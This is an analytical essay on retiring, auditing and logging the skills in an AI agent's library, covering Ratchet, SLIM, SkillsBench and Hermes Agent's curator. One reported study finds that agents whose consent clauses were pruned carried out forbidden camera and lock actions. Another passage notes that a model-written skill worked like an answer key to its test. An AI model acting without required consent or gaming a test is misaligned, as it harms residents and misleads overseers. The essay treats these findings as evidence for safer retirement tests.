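A score of −0.10 corresponds to a pass rate of 45 per cent, and the rate without the skill doesn't enter the calculation. A skill that raises the pass rate on hard problems from 26 to 40 per cent gets a score of −0.20, and Ratchet retires it once it has 100 trials. A harmful skill can get a good score if the router uses it on easy problems:

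| Pass rate without the skill | Pass rate with it | Real effect (points) | Ratchet's score | Decision after 100 trials |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 26% | 58% | +32 | +0.16 | Keep |
| 26% | 40% | +14 | −0.20 | Retire |
| 65% | 50% | −15 | 0.00 | Keep |
| 90% | 70% | −20 | +0.40 | Keep |

This flaw offers a simpler explanation for the harsh version's failure than the one Zhang and colleagues give, which is unlucky results in small samples. A threshold of zero requires a skill to succeed on more than half its problems, and the model alone solved only about a quarter of them. A skill that raised the rate from 26 to 40 per cent would fail a check at 20 trials about 87 per cent of the time. A system with this threshold would remove most of its useful skills merely because they deal with hard problems. The standard version may have avoided this because so few of its skills reached 100 trials.

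Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their retirement rule "measures correlation, not causation". The critic labels a skill as having helped, hurt or made no difference, but this doesn't solve the problem because it is given only failures and has no runs without the skill for comparison. Its labels also aren't used in the score.

Comparing tasks that used a component with tasks that did not would be no better, because the router doesn't choose at random which tasks use it. Suppose the accounts agent uses convert-currency only for foreign invoices and gets 60 per cent of them right, against 90 per cent of domestic ones. The comparison would make the skill look harmful even if the agent would get only 30 per cent of the foreign invoices right without it, in which case the skill would be one of the most useful in the library. To measure the skill's effect, the system has to process the same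 invoices with and without it, or withhold it at random, as TrackRL does.

### A guarantee that guarantees very little

Zhang and colleagues offer a proof that Ratchet's library cannot drift far below the performance of the model without skills:

$$\mathbb E[\text{pass rate}]\ge\mathbb E[p_0]-(\tau+\epsilon)-C\delta.$$

Here $\tau$ is the retirement threshold, 0.10, and $C$ is the cap, 50. The proof allows an error of up to $\epsilon$ in each skill's score, and $\delta$ is the chance that a score's error is larger. If every score is within this tolerance, no surviving skill can lower the pass rate by more than $\tau+\epsilon$. The chance that at least one of the $C$ scores is outside it is at most $C\delta$, and in that case the pass rate might fall to zero.

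With $\epsilon$ at about 0.20 and $\delta$ at 0.001, Zhang and colleagues get a maximum loss of 0.10 + 0.20 + 0.05, or 35 percentage points. The model solved only 25.8 per cent of the problems without skills, so on this test the guarantee would hold even if the model solved none of them with skills.

The calculation also uses the wrong version of Hoeffding's inequality, a standard limit on how far an average is likely to stray from its true value. Their version applies to results between 0 and 1, whereas Ratchet counts a failure as −1 and a success as 1. For that wider range, the chance that a score is too high by more than $\epsilon$ after $N$ trials is at most

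$$\delta=e^{-N\epsilon^2/2}.$$

With 100 trials and a tolerance of 0.20, $\delta$ is about 0.135, not 0.001. Multiplying by the cap of 50 gives 6.8. Since no pass rate can fall by more than 1, the guarantee then excludes nothing. To bring $\delta$ down to 0.001 at the same tolerance, each skill needs about 346 trials. (The proof needs only this one-sided limit. A limit on errors in both directions, which Zhang and colleagues state, gives a $\delta$ of 0.27 and requires 381 trials.)

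The proof defines a skill's contribution as the pass rate with the skill minus the pass rate without it, and assumes that Ratchet's score is an unbiased estimate of this difference. The score estimates $2p-1$ instead, so more trials would not repair the proof. The skill that lowers the pass rate from 90 to 70 per cent would survive any number of trials, and so would one that lowered it from 95 to 50. The proof also does not cover skills with fewer than 100 trials, which probably made up most of the library.

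Zhang and colleagues argue that the cap is necessary because the formula has no finite limit without it. The cap matters less than they suggest, because $\delta$ shrinks exponentially as trials accumulate. With a corrected score, doubling the cap to 100 at the same overall risk would raise the required trials per skill only from 346 to 381.

### What SkillsBench measured

The argument for Ratchet starts with results from SkillsBench, a set of professional tasks that agents attempt with and without skills. Zhang and colleagues say that skills written by people raised the pass rate by 16.2 points, while skills written by models changed it by 0.0 points. They conclude that models write adequate skills but manage them badly.

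*SkillsBench* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) does report the 16.2-point gain from expert-written skills, an average over seven combinations of model and agent software on 84 tasks. For model-written skills, it reports an average change of −1.3 points over five combinations, with a range of −5.6 to +1.4. In the current version of the benchmark (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026), which covers 18 combinations and 87 tasks, expert-written skills raised the average pass rate from 33.9 to 50.5 per cent. Model-written skills were tested on three of those combinations and lowered the pass rate by 8.1 to 11.5 points. *Evolve Where It Matters* (2026) points out that some tasks were removed between versions and others changed, so figures from different versions are not directly comparable.

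None of this is evidence about library management, because the skills did not accumulate from task to task and there was no ageing library to maintain. In both versions, the model also wrote its skills before solving the task, with no record of earlier attempts to learn from.

Li and colleagues examined twelve runs with model-written skills to find out what had gone wrong. In ten of them, the agent never opened or mentioned the skills. In another case, a skill wrongly gave the units of a 3D scan as millimetres, and the agent's answer was off by a factor of a thousand. The researchers later changed the test to accept the millimetre reading as well. The clearest success came from a skill that listed the exact items the test would check. A contribution score based on the same task would rate that skill very highly, even though it is closer to an answer key than to a reusable procedure. Retirement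 tests therefore need tasks that the skill's author has not seen, just as admission tests do.

Even good skills can do harm on some tasks. The expert skills lowered the average pass rate on 13 of the 87 tasks, by up to 7.4 points. On those tasks, they tended to prescribe an elaborate procedure when the agent already had a simpler one that worked. In the first version of the benchmark, the worst loss was 39.3 points. *SoK* (2026), a review of research on agent skills, links that loss to conflicting guidance on tasks the model already did well. An operator who finds this pattern could narrow the skill's description so that the router stops choosing it for those tasks, and keep it for the rest.

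### Switching one skill off at a time

The design of SkillsBench is what a contribution score needs: the same task from the same starting point, with and without the skills. Shen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamic Skill Lifecycle Management for Agentic Reinforcement Learning*, apply this comparison to individual skills. Their system, SLIM, trains a small language model by trial and error and audits some of its skills every ten training steps. The contribution of skill $s$ is

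$$\Delta(s)=\text{Perf}(V_s;A)-\text{Perf}(V_s;A\setminus\{s\}),$$

where $A$ is the active set, $V_s$ is the set of test tasks on which the agent currently uses $s$, and Perf is the success rate. The second term comes from running the same tasks with $s$ switched off and every other skill still available. If another skill can take over, $s$ gets little credit.

SLIM smooths the results over successive audits and then applies these rules, with the settings for ALFWorld, the simulated household tasks:

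| Decision | Condition |
|---|---|
| Retain the skill | Its contribution is at least 3 points |
| Retire the skill | Its contribution is below 0.1 points in three audits running, after at least 30 uses |
| Write a new skill | Tasks using the current skill succeed less than 40% of the time, with at least 20 failures, and its contribution is below 3 points |

A skill whose contribution lies between 0.1 and 3 points stays active until later audits produce a clearer result. The skill that raised a pass rate from 26 to 40 per cent would contribute 14 points, so SLIM would retain it. SLIM also would not write a new skill in response to the low success rate, because it does so only where the existing skill contributes little.

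When skills overlap, it matters whether they are removed together or one at a time. Suppose the accounts agent has two nearly identical skills for Portuguese invoices. Switching off either one changes nothing, because the agent uses the other, so each has a measured contribution of zero. A system that retired both after the same audit would lose the ability. SLIM removes one skill and measures the success rate again with the smaller library before auditing the next. COMPOSER discards its old statistics for a similar reason.

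Shen and colleagues compared SLIM with two systems that follow simpler policies. SkillRL keeps adding skills and ended with 73, while Skill0 removes them on a schedule until none are left. SLIM started with 38 skills, increased them to 46 and ended with 21. On ALFWorld it completed 87.5 per cent of tasks, against 75.0 for SkillRL and 74.2 for Skill0. When Skill0 removed its last skills, its validation success rate fell from 92.2 to 76.6 per cent by the next check.

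The study also includes the test that Ratchet lacks. With retirement switched off, SLIM's success rate fell from 87.5 to 73.4 per cent. Keeping and deleting skills at random gave 68.8 per cent. Holding the library at 38 skills, by removing the least recently used skill after each addition, gave 75.6 per cent. The choice of skills therefore seems to matter more than their number. Each figure is a single result from a fairly small test, and the 95 per cent confidence interval for SLIM's lead over SkillRL runs from 3.1 to 21.9 percentage points. SLIM kept its lead when the researchers repeated the whole training three times, averaging 88.0 per cent against SkillRL's 76.3.

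SLIM retires skills throughout training, which may explain why retirement helped it more than late deletion helped in the experiment by Shang and colleagues.

How often an agent used a skill was a poor guide to the skill's value. Two of SLIM's most frequently used skills added only 6 and 8 points on the tasks that used them, while another frequently used skill added 28. On a second benchmark, for question answering with a search tool, the trained model did equally well with and without its skills, only four of which remained.

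### How much evidence a retirement needs

SLIM compares the right things, but it compares them on very few tasks. Each validation pass on ALFWorld covers 32 tasks, and a given skill applies to only some of them. One task is therefore worth at least 3 points, so a single audit cannot distinguish a contribution of 0.1 points from one of 1 point. Shen and colleagues give a formula for the sampling error that uses the correct range of −1 to 1:

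$$\sigma=\sqrt{\frac{2\ln(2/\delta)}{n}}.$$

With 32 pairs of runs and a 5 per cent chance of error, $\sigma$ is 48 points. The formula assumes the worst possible variation, so the typical error is much smaller, but a useful skill could still have a measured contribution of zero in one audit. Requiring three low audits in a row makes such mistakes less common. The minimum of 30 uses helps less than it seems to, because it counts how often the agent used the skill, not how often anyone tested the agent without it.

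Shen and colleagues also tried other retirement thresholds. Success was 83.6 per cent with a threshold of zero, 87.5 at 0.1 points, 85.9 at 0.5 and 82.0 at 1 point. They take this as evidence that a middle value works best. All these thresholds are smaller than the effect of one task, and repeated runs with the same settings varied by a point or two, so chance probably explains a good part of the pattern.

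Suppose the accounts agent has a skill for badly scanned invoices, and the office wants to know whether it raises accuracy from 26 to 40 per cent. Detecting a difference of that size takes about 173 invoices with the skill and 173 without it, by the sample-size formula used for admission tests. If twenty bad scans arrive each month, a test that withholds the skill from a random half of them would take more than seventeen months and cause avoidable mistakes. Replaying stored scans in a sandbox, once with the skill and once without, is far quicker if the office has the correct totals for them.

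The accounts agent would need audits less often than SLIM. SLIM's model keeps learning, so a skill can become unnecessary within a training run of only about 20 hours. An agent with fixed weights changes only when someone replaces its base model or when its tools, instructions or library change, although the invoices it handles can also change. It makes sense to repeat the comparison after any of these changes, or when staff suddenly have to make more corrections.

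The office should not let the agent retire a component on its pass rate alone. A rule based on the difference between the two runs can treat harmful and useless components differently. If the whole confidence interval for the difference is below zero, the component does harm and should leave the active set. If the interval runs from −2 to +2 points, the component has little effect either way, and Minton's formula suggests looking at the burden of keeping it. A short skill that the router seldom confuses with another adds almost no burden. A skill should go if its description leads the router to send it invoices meant for read-invoice. The office can measure that burden by switching the skill off and checking whether read-invoice gets more invoices right.

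## Components that are rarely used but still needed

An operator may want to retire a component because it is harmful, redundant, superseded or unused. Running the same tasks with and without the component reveals whether it is harmful or redundant. If it is redundant, the results are the same either way, because another component or the base model already does its job.

A superseded component describes something that has since changed, and an operator can often find the mismatch by inspection. *When Instruction Files Go Stale* (2026) describes a software project whose instructions for coding agents included a test command for a directory that no longer existed. An agent fixed a bug and ran the command to check its work, but no tests ran. The check took one call with a corrected instruction and two with no instruction. *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents* (2026) cites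 a check of 356 public projects, 23 per cent of which had instruction files that referred to missing code.

Disuse is the weakest of the four reasons, because it shows only that a situation has not come up lately.

### How often a needed skill looks idle

Suppose the accounts agent has a skill called restore-ledger, which explains how to rebuild the ledger from a backup after its database becomes corrupted. The office needs it once in two years on average. If those needs arrive at random, the chance that none arises in $t$ days is

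$$P(\text{idle})=e^{-t/730}.$$

That is 96 per cent for 30 days and 88 per cent for 90 days, the inactivity thresholds that the open-source assistant Hermes Agent applies to its skills. The same formula, with other intervals in place of 730 days, gives:

| Average time between needs | Chance of an idle 30 days | Chance of an idle 90 days |
|---|---|---|
| One week | 1.4% | Below 0.01% |
| One month | 37% | 5% |
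| Three months | 72% | 37% |
| One year | 92% | 78% |
| Two years | 96% | 88% |

An idle window is reasonable evidence against a skill that the office expects to use every week, but almost none against a rarely needed skill such as restore-ledger. If a skill is equally likely to be useless or to be needed once in two years, 90 idle days raise the chance that it is useless only from 50 to 53 per cent. The office would have to watch for six years before a skill needed that rarely had less than a 5 per cent chance of staying idle throughout. The evidence is even weaker for seasonal skills, such as one for the annual accounts, because they are certain to sit idle for most of the year.

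Keeping such a skill is usually cheap. An agent that reads a 100-token description before each of 50 tasks a day reads about 3.7 million tokens in two years, which costs about $11 at $3 per million. By Minton's utility measure, one recovery that saves a day of work easily outweighs that cost, unless the description also leads the router to make mistakes.

### Experiments in which deleting unused components worked

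*Demystifying the Autoresearch Harness* (Tam, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) compared three ways of managing an agent's skills. Deleting any skill that the agent had not selected for five attempts in a row gave the best average result, 4.1 per cent above an unmanaged library. Turning proven skills into permanent rules gained 3.0 per cent, and merging similar skills gained 2.2 per cent. In one setting, deletion left 31 skills instead of 312.

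However, each library began empty and served a single task, which the agent attempted 50 or 100 times. A skill that went unselected for five attempts was probably no longer relevant to that task. An office agent moves between many tasks, so five unrelated jobs in a row don't show whether it still needs restore-ledger.

*How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents* (2025) tests memory deletion on a more varied stream of work. For an agent that answered questions about hospital records, deleting seldom-retrieved memories cut the store from 1,012 memories to 302 and left accuracy at 39 per cent. Deleting memories with poor measured results raised accuracy to 42.7 per cent but left 784 memories in the store. This second method depends on a good judge of results. When a less reliable judge managed the memories of an agent that detected network attacks, the second method lowered accuracy from 60.7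 to 53.1 per cent, while deleting seldom-retrieved memories lowered it only to 59.6 per cent.

Disuse is therefore a fairly good guide to which components can be removed without lowering average accuracy. But average accuracy barely changes when the system loses an ability it rarely needs. If one task in a thousand needs restore-ledger, losing it completely lowers the average by at most 0.1 percentage points. *Memory in the Age of AI Agents* (2025), a survey, warns that deleting the least recently used memories can remove essential knowledge that an agent rarely needs.

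*Cortex* (Giampieri, 2026) treats disuse more cautiously. It tests a coding agent's skills and rules by removing one at a time and rerunning saved tasks. It uses usage figures to help choose which items to test, but never to decide whether to delete one. If the agent did not use an item in any of the test runs and removing it did not worsen the results, Cortex labels the item "unmeasured" and keeps it. This caution leaves some unnecessary items in place. In a trial with four planted items, Cortex reached the expected verdict on only two, and it kept a useless skill because two tasks happened to pass less often without it.

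The office can get evidence without waiting two years by corrupting a copy of the ledger in a sandbox and asking the agent to recover it, with and without restore-ledger. This test would also show whether the instructions still match the current database.

### When there is no other way to solve the problem

PRODIGY, the planner that Minton studied, could lose any learned rule and still solve its problems by searching from scratch. In *Remembering to Forget*, Smyth and Keane (1995) pointed out that deletion is much more dangerous in case-based reasoning. A case-based program stores solved problems, called cases, and adapts the closest one to each new problem. It has no other method, so deleting the wrong case makes some problems permanently unsolvable. Smyth and Keane use "competence" to mean the range of problems a program can solve, as distinct from its speed.

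Nobody can list every future problem, so they use the stored cases as a sample of them. For a case $c$ in the collection $C$, they define

$$\text{Coverage}(c)=\{c'\in C: c \text{ can solve } c'\},$$

$$\text{Reachable}(c)=\{c'\in C: c' \text{ can solve } c\},$$

where "can solve" means that the program can adapt the stored solution to the other problem. These two sets determine four categories, which also fit the accounts library:

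| Category | Meaning | Effect of deleting it | Example for the accounts agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pivotal | No other case can solve its problem | An immediate loss of competence | restore-ledger |
| Spanning | It links areas that other cases already cover | None, unless one of those cases also goes | A skill for credit notes and refunds, alongside a separate skill for each |
| Support | It belongs to a group of cases with the same coverage | None until the last of the group goes | Two nearly identical skills for Portuguese invoices |
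| Auxiliary | Another case covers everything it covers and more | A loss of speed only | A skill for one supplier whose invoices read-invoice already handles |

The footprint deletion policy removes auxiliary cases first, then support cases from the largest group, then spanning cases, and pivotal cases only as a last resort. The program updates the categories after each deletion. For example, if a group of support cases shrinks to one, the remaining case may become pivotal. A second version chooses between cases in the same category by deleting the one with the lowest utility on Minton's measure.

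Smyth and Keane tested these policies on a program that valued houses. It started with 50 cases, which were enough to solve all 160 test problems. It could add cases as it worked, but once it held 75 it had to delete one before adding another. Both footprint policies kept competence at 100 per cent. Random deletion reduced it to 86 per cent, and Minton's utility measure alone reduced it to 80 per cent. Each policy was run only once, so the gap between 86 and 80 could be chance, but competence began to fall under both random deletion and the utility measure almost as soon as deletions started.

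In a second experiment, the limit ranged from 5 to 95 cases. The original collection had 20 pivotal cases, 5 auxiliary cases and 25 support cases in seven groups. Full competence therefore needed all 20 pivotal cases and one from each group, a minimum of 27. With a limit just above 25, the footprint policies reached about 90 per cent competence and the others about 60 per cent. The collection had no spanning cases, so the experiments provide little evidence of how well the policy handles them.

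The results come from one small program and depend on the stored cases resembling future problems. But the classification is useful for rare needs because it does not depend on how often a case is needed. A case that the program needs once in ten years is still pivotal if nothing else can solve its problem.

### When the base model counts as the fallback

A language model can attempt almost any task without a skill, so an agent seems more like PRODIGY than like the house-valuing program. But the agent may still need the skill to succeed. *Adaptation-Guided Case Base Maintenance* (2014) notes that a case's contribution to competence depends on what else the program knows. Similarly, a skill that is pivotal with one base model may become auxiliary with a stronger one.

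In *Beyond Gain*, Wang, Yao and colleagues (2026) propose withholding a skill and measuring how well the model does without it. They retire the skill for that model if the model scores at least 80 per cent on requirements that depend on the skill's content. A rule based only on how much the skill changes performance, such as SLIM's, can't distinguish a model that always succeeds from one that always fails, with or without the skill, because the difference is zero in both cases.

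A rule that retires a skill when its effect is under 10 percentage points removed 45 per cent of the skills for which the model failed both with and without help. The test of unaided ability removed 14 per cent. One task was used to decide on retirement and another to check the model's ability, and the figures rest on only 29 decisions. Retiring a skill that doesn't work may do no immediate harm, and deletions under either rule caused no detectable loss on SkillsBench. The danger is that the office assumes the model has the ability, so nobody repairs the skill.

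A high unaided score can also mean that the test was too easy. On nearly half of the tasks where the model scored at least 80 per cent alone, the skill did not noticeably help any of the other models either. Wang and colleagues therefore ignore a high score unless the skill helps at least one other model on the same task. Across four models, 37 per cent of skills received contradictory verdicts, so skills need to be tested again when the base model changes, even if the new model is generally stronger.

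The test must also include local facts. Wang and colleagues set aside details such as a project's filename because learning them doesn't build general ability. The location of the office's backups is that kind of detail, but a model can't recover the ledger without it, however much it knows about databases.

The base model's ability to do a task is irrelevant to whether a rule about permission is still needed. In *Safe Skill Retirement for Physical Agents*, Zhan, Ma and Haddadi (2026) tested twelve skills for controlling devices such as cameras and door locks. For each of four models, they deleted every clause that the model could do without on authorised requests. This removed more than 94 per cent of the clauses, and the models still completed authorised requests about as well as before. They then repeated the requests with one condition unmet, such as a resident's consent. The models carried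 out forbidden actions in 265 of 432 attempts, compared with 38 when they had the full skills.

The consent rules had looked redundant because everyone in the original tests had consented. So if the accounts library has a rule that a second person must approve large payments, its retirement test must include a large payment that nobody has approved.

### Components that other components call

Usage figures can also miss components that run regularly. If the agent counts only the router's choices, a skill that another skill calls will seem unused however often it runs. A scheduled job may call a component only once a year. *Graph-of-Skills* (2026) reports that searching by similarity can miss a skill's prerequisites, so a dependency between skills is not always obvious from their text either.

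Suppose the accounts agent has these components, among others:

| Component | Router's choices in 90 days | What calls it |
|---|---|---|
| read-invoice | 1,240 | The router and replay-invoices |
| archive-year | 0 | A job that runs at the end of each year |
| restore-ledger | 0 | The router, after a corruption |
| replay-invoices | 0 | restore-ledger |
| find-backup | 0 | archive-year and restore-ledger |
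| fax-cover-sheet | 0 | Nothing |

A 90-day inactivity rule would retire five of the six. A safer rule starts from a set $K$ of things that must keep working, which includes scheduled jobs, components in regular use and pivotal components. It then follows every chain of calls from them and allows the retirement of $c$ only if

$$c\notin\text{Reach}(K),$$

where $\text{Reach}(K)$ contains $K$ and everything it calls, directly or indirectly. The year-end job leads to archive-year and then to find-backup. As a pivotal component, restore-ledger is in $K$ itself, and it leads to find-backup, replay-invoices and read-invoice. Only fax-cover-sheet is left to retire.

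Suppose the office later moves to an accounting service that restores its own database, and removes restore-ledger from $K$. The office can then remove replay-invoices too, because restore-ledger was its only caller, but it has to keep find-backup because archive-year still needs it. Counting callers gives the same answer here, but it fails when two obsolete skills call each other, because each always has a caller.

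Dependencies have to be checked before a component is retired. *Self-Evolving Neuro-Symbolic Skills for Tool-Augmented Spatial Reasoning* (2026) describes the opposite order, in which the system prunes unreliable or inactive entries and then repairs or discards the skills that depended on them. That could break a recovery procedure months before anyone needs it. The dependency graph also has to be complete. A log of calls should cover at least a year to include annual jobs, and the office still has to ask whether outside programs use the component.

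A rule for retiring unused components therefore needs two conditions:

1. Nothing that must keep working depends on the component, directly or through other components.
2. Another component, or the current base model alone, has passed a test of the same job, including any request that the component exists to block. If the office no longer has that job, this condition does not apply.

A rarely used component stays if nobody has checked whether an alternative exists and whether other components depend on it. The skill graph in *SkillOps* could help with both checks, because it records which skills are alternatives to each other and which depend on each other.

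### Removing a component and removing its influence

Four actions that people often call "removal" have different effects:

| Action | What changes | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Retirement | The component leaves the active set | Possibly its content, and everything made from it |
| Archiving | The system stores the retired component so that it can return | Its content and history, and everything made from it |
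| Deletion | The system erases the component's content | Everything made from it |
| Unlearning | The system also removes its influence from later components and weights | Ideally, only what would exist without it |

Archiving an unused component is usually enough, provided that the agent can find it again. *SELM* (2026) moves retired skills to a "graveyard" that later searches exclude. That suits a harmful skill, but it would leave the agent unable to find restore-ledger when the database fails. The Kumiho system in *Graph-Based Personalized Memory for LLM Agents* (2026) handles this better by leaving deprecated memories out of ordinary searches but returning them on explicit request. The accounts agent could search its archive whenever no active component fits the task.

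Deletion is necessary when the content itself is the problem, such as a customer's bank details in a memory, but it often fails to remove the information. In *AfterDeleteBench*, Saleh, Nahavandi and colleagues (2026) gave an agent a secret code, let the system summarise its records, and then deleted the original record. A single question recovered the code in about two thirds of cases, but never from matched agents that had not received it. The summary was just the records joined together, so the experiment shows how deleted information can survive, but not how often ordinary summaries preserve it. Recovery fell to zero when the researchers removed or rebuilt every summary that drew on the deleted record, which is possible only if the system has tracked the sources of every summary.

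Thorough removal can also remove a lot of useful material. Zhao, Dai and colleagues (2026) found in *MEMOREPAIR* that six existing memory systems left 70 to 89 per cent of the affected material in use after deletions on one benchmark. Their method withdraws everything derived from the deleted source, then tries to rebuild it from what remains. Even when they attempted every possible repair, only 24.6 per cent of the repairable items returned to use on that benchmark, and 5.5 per cent on another.

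Some derived items draw on several sources and should be kept when only some of those sources are deleted. *Agentic Unlearning* (2026) counts the sources behind each summary to separate summaries that depend only on deleted memories from those that other memories also support.

It is harder to remove a component's influence from weights than from text. If the office trained its supplier-letters adapter on reminders written with an old version of draft-reminder, deleting that version leaves its influence in the adapter. The most reliable remedy is to retrain the adapter without those reminders, starting from a version that was never trained on them.

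Harmful skills leave the same kind of trace, which is why deleting them late helped so little in the experiment by Shang and colleagues. After retiring a harmful component, the office should find and retest everything the agent made from it.

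## What a record of each change should contain

An office can find everything its agent made from a retired component only if something recorded each change at the time. A change ledger is an append-only record with one entry for each creation, edit, retirement or restoration of a component. "Append-only" means that programs may add entries but may not alter or remove earlier ones. Three other kinds of record overlap with the ledger. Hermes Agent, which writes and maintains its own skills, keeps all four:

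| Record | Contents | In Hermes Agent |
|---|---|---|
| Change ledger | Each change, with who made it and on what evidence | One file with an entry for every change to a skill |
| Usage log | How often and how recently the agent used each component | Counters and dates for each skill |
| Version history | The content of earlier versions | Copies of old files, and snapshots of the library |
| Run report | Everything that one maintenance run did | A dated folder for each run |

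None of the other three records can replace the ledger. A usage log may show that the agent loaded a skill twelve times, but not what evidence led someone to rewrite the skill after the sixth. A version history contains the text from before and after the rewrite, but as Li points out, ordinary version control records who edited a file and when, not which task runs or tests justified accepting the edit. A run report omits edits the agent makes between maintenance runs.

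### How Hermes Agent maintains its skills

Nous Research's *Curator* documents the part of Hermes that does this maintenance. Every skill that the curator manages is active, stale or archived. A skill becomes stale after 14 days without use, and after 30 days the curator moves it to an archive folder, from which the user can restore it. The curator never deletes a skill automatically.

The default waits are now 14 and 30 days, down from 30 and 90 in earlier releases. The old numbers still appear in a later passage of the documentation and in the status display reproduced in CodeCut's *Hermes Agent Can Write Its Own Skills*. The change matters because a skill that the office needs about once a month is far more likely to sit idle for 30 days than for 90.

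The curator runs when at least seven days have passed since the last run and the agent has been idle for two hours. It first applies the inactivity rules with ordinary code. In a second stage, which is off by default, a language model looks for overlapping skills and merges them. This typically takes 50 to 100 calls to the model.

The curator does not archive a skill that the agent has never used until it is at least 14 days old, because, according to Nous Research, "Zero uses is absence of evidence". It also skips any skill that a scheduled job refers to, even if the user has paused the job. Users can pin a skill to stop both the curator and the agent from removing it, but the agent can still rewrite its content. So can the background review, in which a copy of the agent looks through recent work for lessons. Users can require their own approval before such edits take effect.

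Each ledger entry has four parts:

- the actor, which is the curator, the agent or the user;
- the action, such as create, patch, archive or restore;
- the evidence, such as the session that led to the change or, for a merged skill, the name of the skill that absorbed it;
- the path and hash of each file before and after the change.

Hermes stores the contents of the files separately, so a user can undo a single edit without affecting other skills. Before a merging run, it also takes a snapshot of the whole active library, and by default it keeps the latest two snapshots. Restoring a snapshot does not roll back the ledger, so the ledger still shows the mistake after it has been corrected.

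The documented list of actions does not include pinning or unpinning. If a user unpins a skill and the curator archives it a month later, the ledger will probably show the archiving but not the unpinning that allowed it.

### When logging fails

Nous Research calls the ledger "telemetry, never a gate". If Hermes cannot write an entry, the change still goes through. *fix(curator): defer first run and add --dry-run preview* (teknium1, 2026) justifies a similar choice about snapshots on the grounds that a temporary disk problem should not silently disable the curator forever. This approach is sensible for a personal assistant, since most edits are small and the user can usually repair a bad one.

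If the program fails to write an entry, an auditor sees the same ledger as if nothing had changed. The failure can also be deliberate, since anyone who can fill the disk or remove the program's permission to write to the ledger can then change skills without leaving an entry.

The file hashes allow a partial check. For each file, the hash before a change should equal the hash after the previous change:

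$$\text{before}_k=\text{after}_{k-1}.$$

The auditor should compare the latest recorded hash with the hash of the file now in use. If they differ, someone changed the file without logging it. This check doesn't identify who made the change or why, and it misses an unlogged edit that someone reversed before the comparison.

Hermes already applies a stricter rule to undoing an edit. It first records the current state, and if it can't, it changes nothing. The accounts office could use the same rule for every change to the active set. The surrounding software would log the intended change, make it, and then log the result, so a crash partway through would leave a visible unfinished entry. While the ledger was unavailable, the agent could keep working with its current library and queue its proposed changes.

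The office would still need an exception for emergencies. If a skill is paying suppliers the wrong amounts, a person should be able to switch it off immediately and write the entry afterwards.

### The cost of dropping old entries

When the ledger grows past 5 MB, Hermes first removes repeated information about unchanged files. If the ledger is still too large, Hermes drops the oldest entries, along with any stored file contents that no remaining entry needs. The limit stops a background feature from slowly filling someone's disk, and users can turn the limit off.

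If an average entry takes 1,000 bytes, 5 MB holds about 5,200 changes. An agent that makes 20 changes a day reaches that limit in under nine months. The oldest entries are deleted first, including those that record the creation of the longest-lived skills, but archived skills stay indefinitely by default. The accounts office could therefore restore a two-year-old skill and find no explanation of why the agent had created it or why anyone had retired it. A long burst of trivial edits would also displace the evidence of an earlier change.

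Ten years of entries at that rate would take up about 73 MB, so a business has little reason to delete any. It can close each full file and move it to cheaper storage. Old versions of the skills may need much more space, and the office could reasonably keep them for a shorter time, provided that it retains their hashes.

### Who wrote a skill and who may prune it

The curator's first public release, on 30 April 2026, treated every skill as agent-made unless it had come with the program or from the public skill hub. One user reported on GitHub that the first automatic run had archived 54 skills, many of which the user had written for private workflows. The run reduced the library from 87 skills to 45, including 12 new ones that combined old material. A fix the next day postponed the first run by a week and added previews and snapshots.

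Later versions replaced the guess about a skill's origin with an explicit marker, but another GitHub report describes a function that still relied on a guess. The hub listed a skill as "getnote", while the skill's own file used a name with Chinese characters, so the function failed to match them and wrongly classified the skill as agent-made.

The new marker is a field called created_by, and the name is misleading. Nous Research explains that the program reads it as permission for the curator to manage the skill, not as a statement of who wrote it:

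| Origin of the skill | Value of created_by | May the curator archive it? |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's background review | agent | Yes |
| The agent, during a conversation | learn | No |
| A person, by hand | Blank | No |
| A person, who later handed it to the curator | agent | Yes |
| Unknown, from before the field existed | Blank | No |

There is a good case for recording permission separately from authorship. Nobody can tell from the records who wrote the oldest skills, and counting Hermes's edits would not help, because the agent often edits skills that people wrote. A wrong guess could lead to someone's work being archived again. Nous Research kept the old field name because it was already in every user's files.

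But an auditor who takes the field's name literally will reach false conclusions. The value "agent" can appear on a skill that a person wrote, and a blank can appear on one that the agent wrote long ago. The field also stays the same when the agent rewrites a person's skill. Two separate fields would avoid this confusion. One would record the author of each version, allow "unknown" as a value, and never change. The other would record who may retire the skill, and each change to it would have its own ledger entry.

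### What a skill record leaves out

Li proposes a record with seven fields that describes a changing skill at one moment. For read-invoice, the fields might contain:

| Field | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| $C$ | When the skill applies | The task involves a supplier's invoice |
| $\pi$ | The procedure | The instructions and scripts |
| $T$ | When to stop | The skill has found every total, or has failed three times |
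| $R$ | How others call it | It takes a file and returns a supplier, date and total |
| $\varphi$ | How to produce a revision | The agent rewrites the step that failed |
| $\nu$ | How to test a revision | A run on 200 stored invoices |
| $\prec$ | Which version replaces which | 1.4.0 replaces 1.3.0 |

The first four fields come from an earlier description of agent skills, and Li added the other three because skills in a changing library need revision, testing and a history. The record describes a skill's state well, but a ledger also has to describe the events that produced it. The field $\nu$ specifies a test without giving its result. The field $\prec$ records that one version replaced another, but not who approved the replacement or which base model was in use.

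Li argues that a system must keep the reason for admitting a skill so that it can revise or remove the skill if the reason no longer holds. The survey also gives an example of a maintenance pass that clarifies an ambiguous step, merges duplicate routines and quarantines a weak skill. In a ledger, each affected skill would need its own entry, with a shared batch number to connect the entries.

### One skill from creation to restoration

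Suppose the accounts agent keeps failing on the Portuguese supplier's invoices and writes a skill called portuguese-invoices. Three months later the office retires it, because a new version of read-invoice seems to do the same job. Then staff notice mistakes in Portuguese credit notes, and the office brings the skill back. The ledger numbers each entry after the configuration it produces, so entry 42 turns configuration 41 into configuration 42. It also has entries for changes to the base model, router, tools and instructions. The hashes here are shortened:

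| Field | Creation | Retirement | Restoration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date (2026) | 3 March | 8 June | 21 September |
| Component | portuguese-invoices 1.0.0 | portuguese-invoices 1.0.0 | portuguese-invoices 1.0.0 |
| Content hash | 4be2 | 4be2 | 4be2 |
| Parent components | read-invoice 1.4.0 | No new parent | No new parent |
| Base model | Revision 2 | Revision 2 | Revision 3 |
| Proposer | Accounts agent, session 8841 | Maintenance job, run 14 | Accounts clerk |
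| Trigger | Five failed invoices, listed by number | Release of read-invoice 2.0.0 | Four staff corrections to credit notes in one week |
| Stated reason | "Portuguese invoices place tax differently" | "Redundant" | "Needed for credit notes" |
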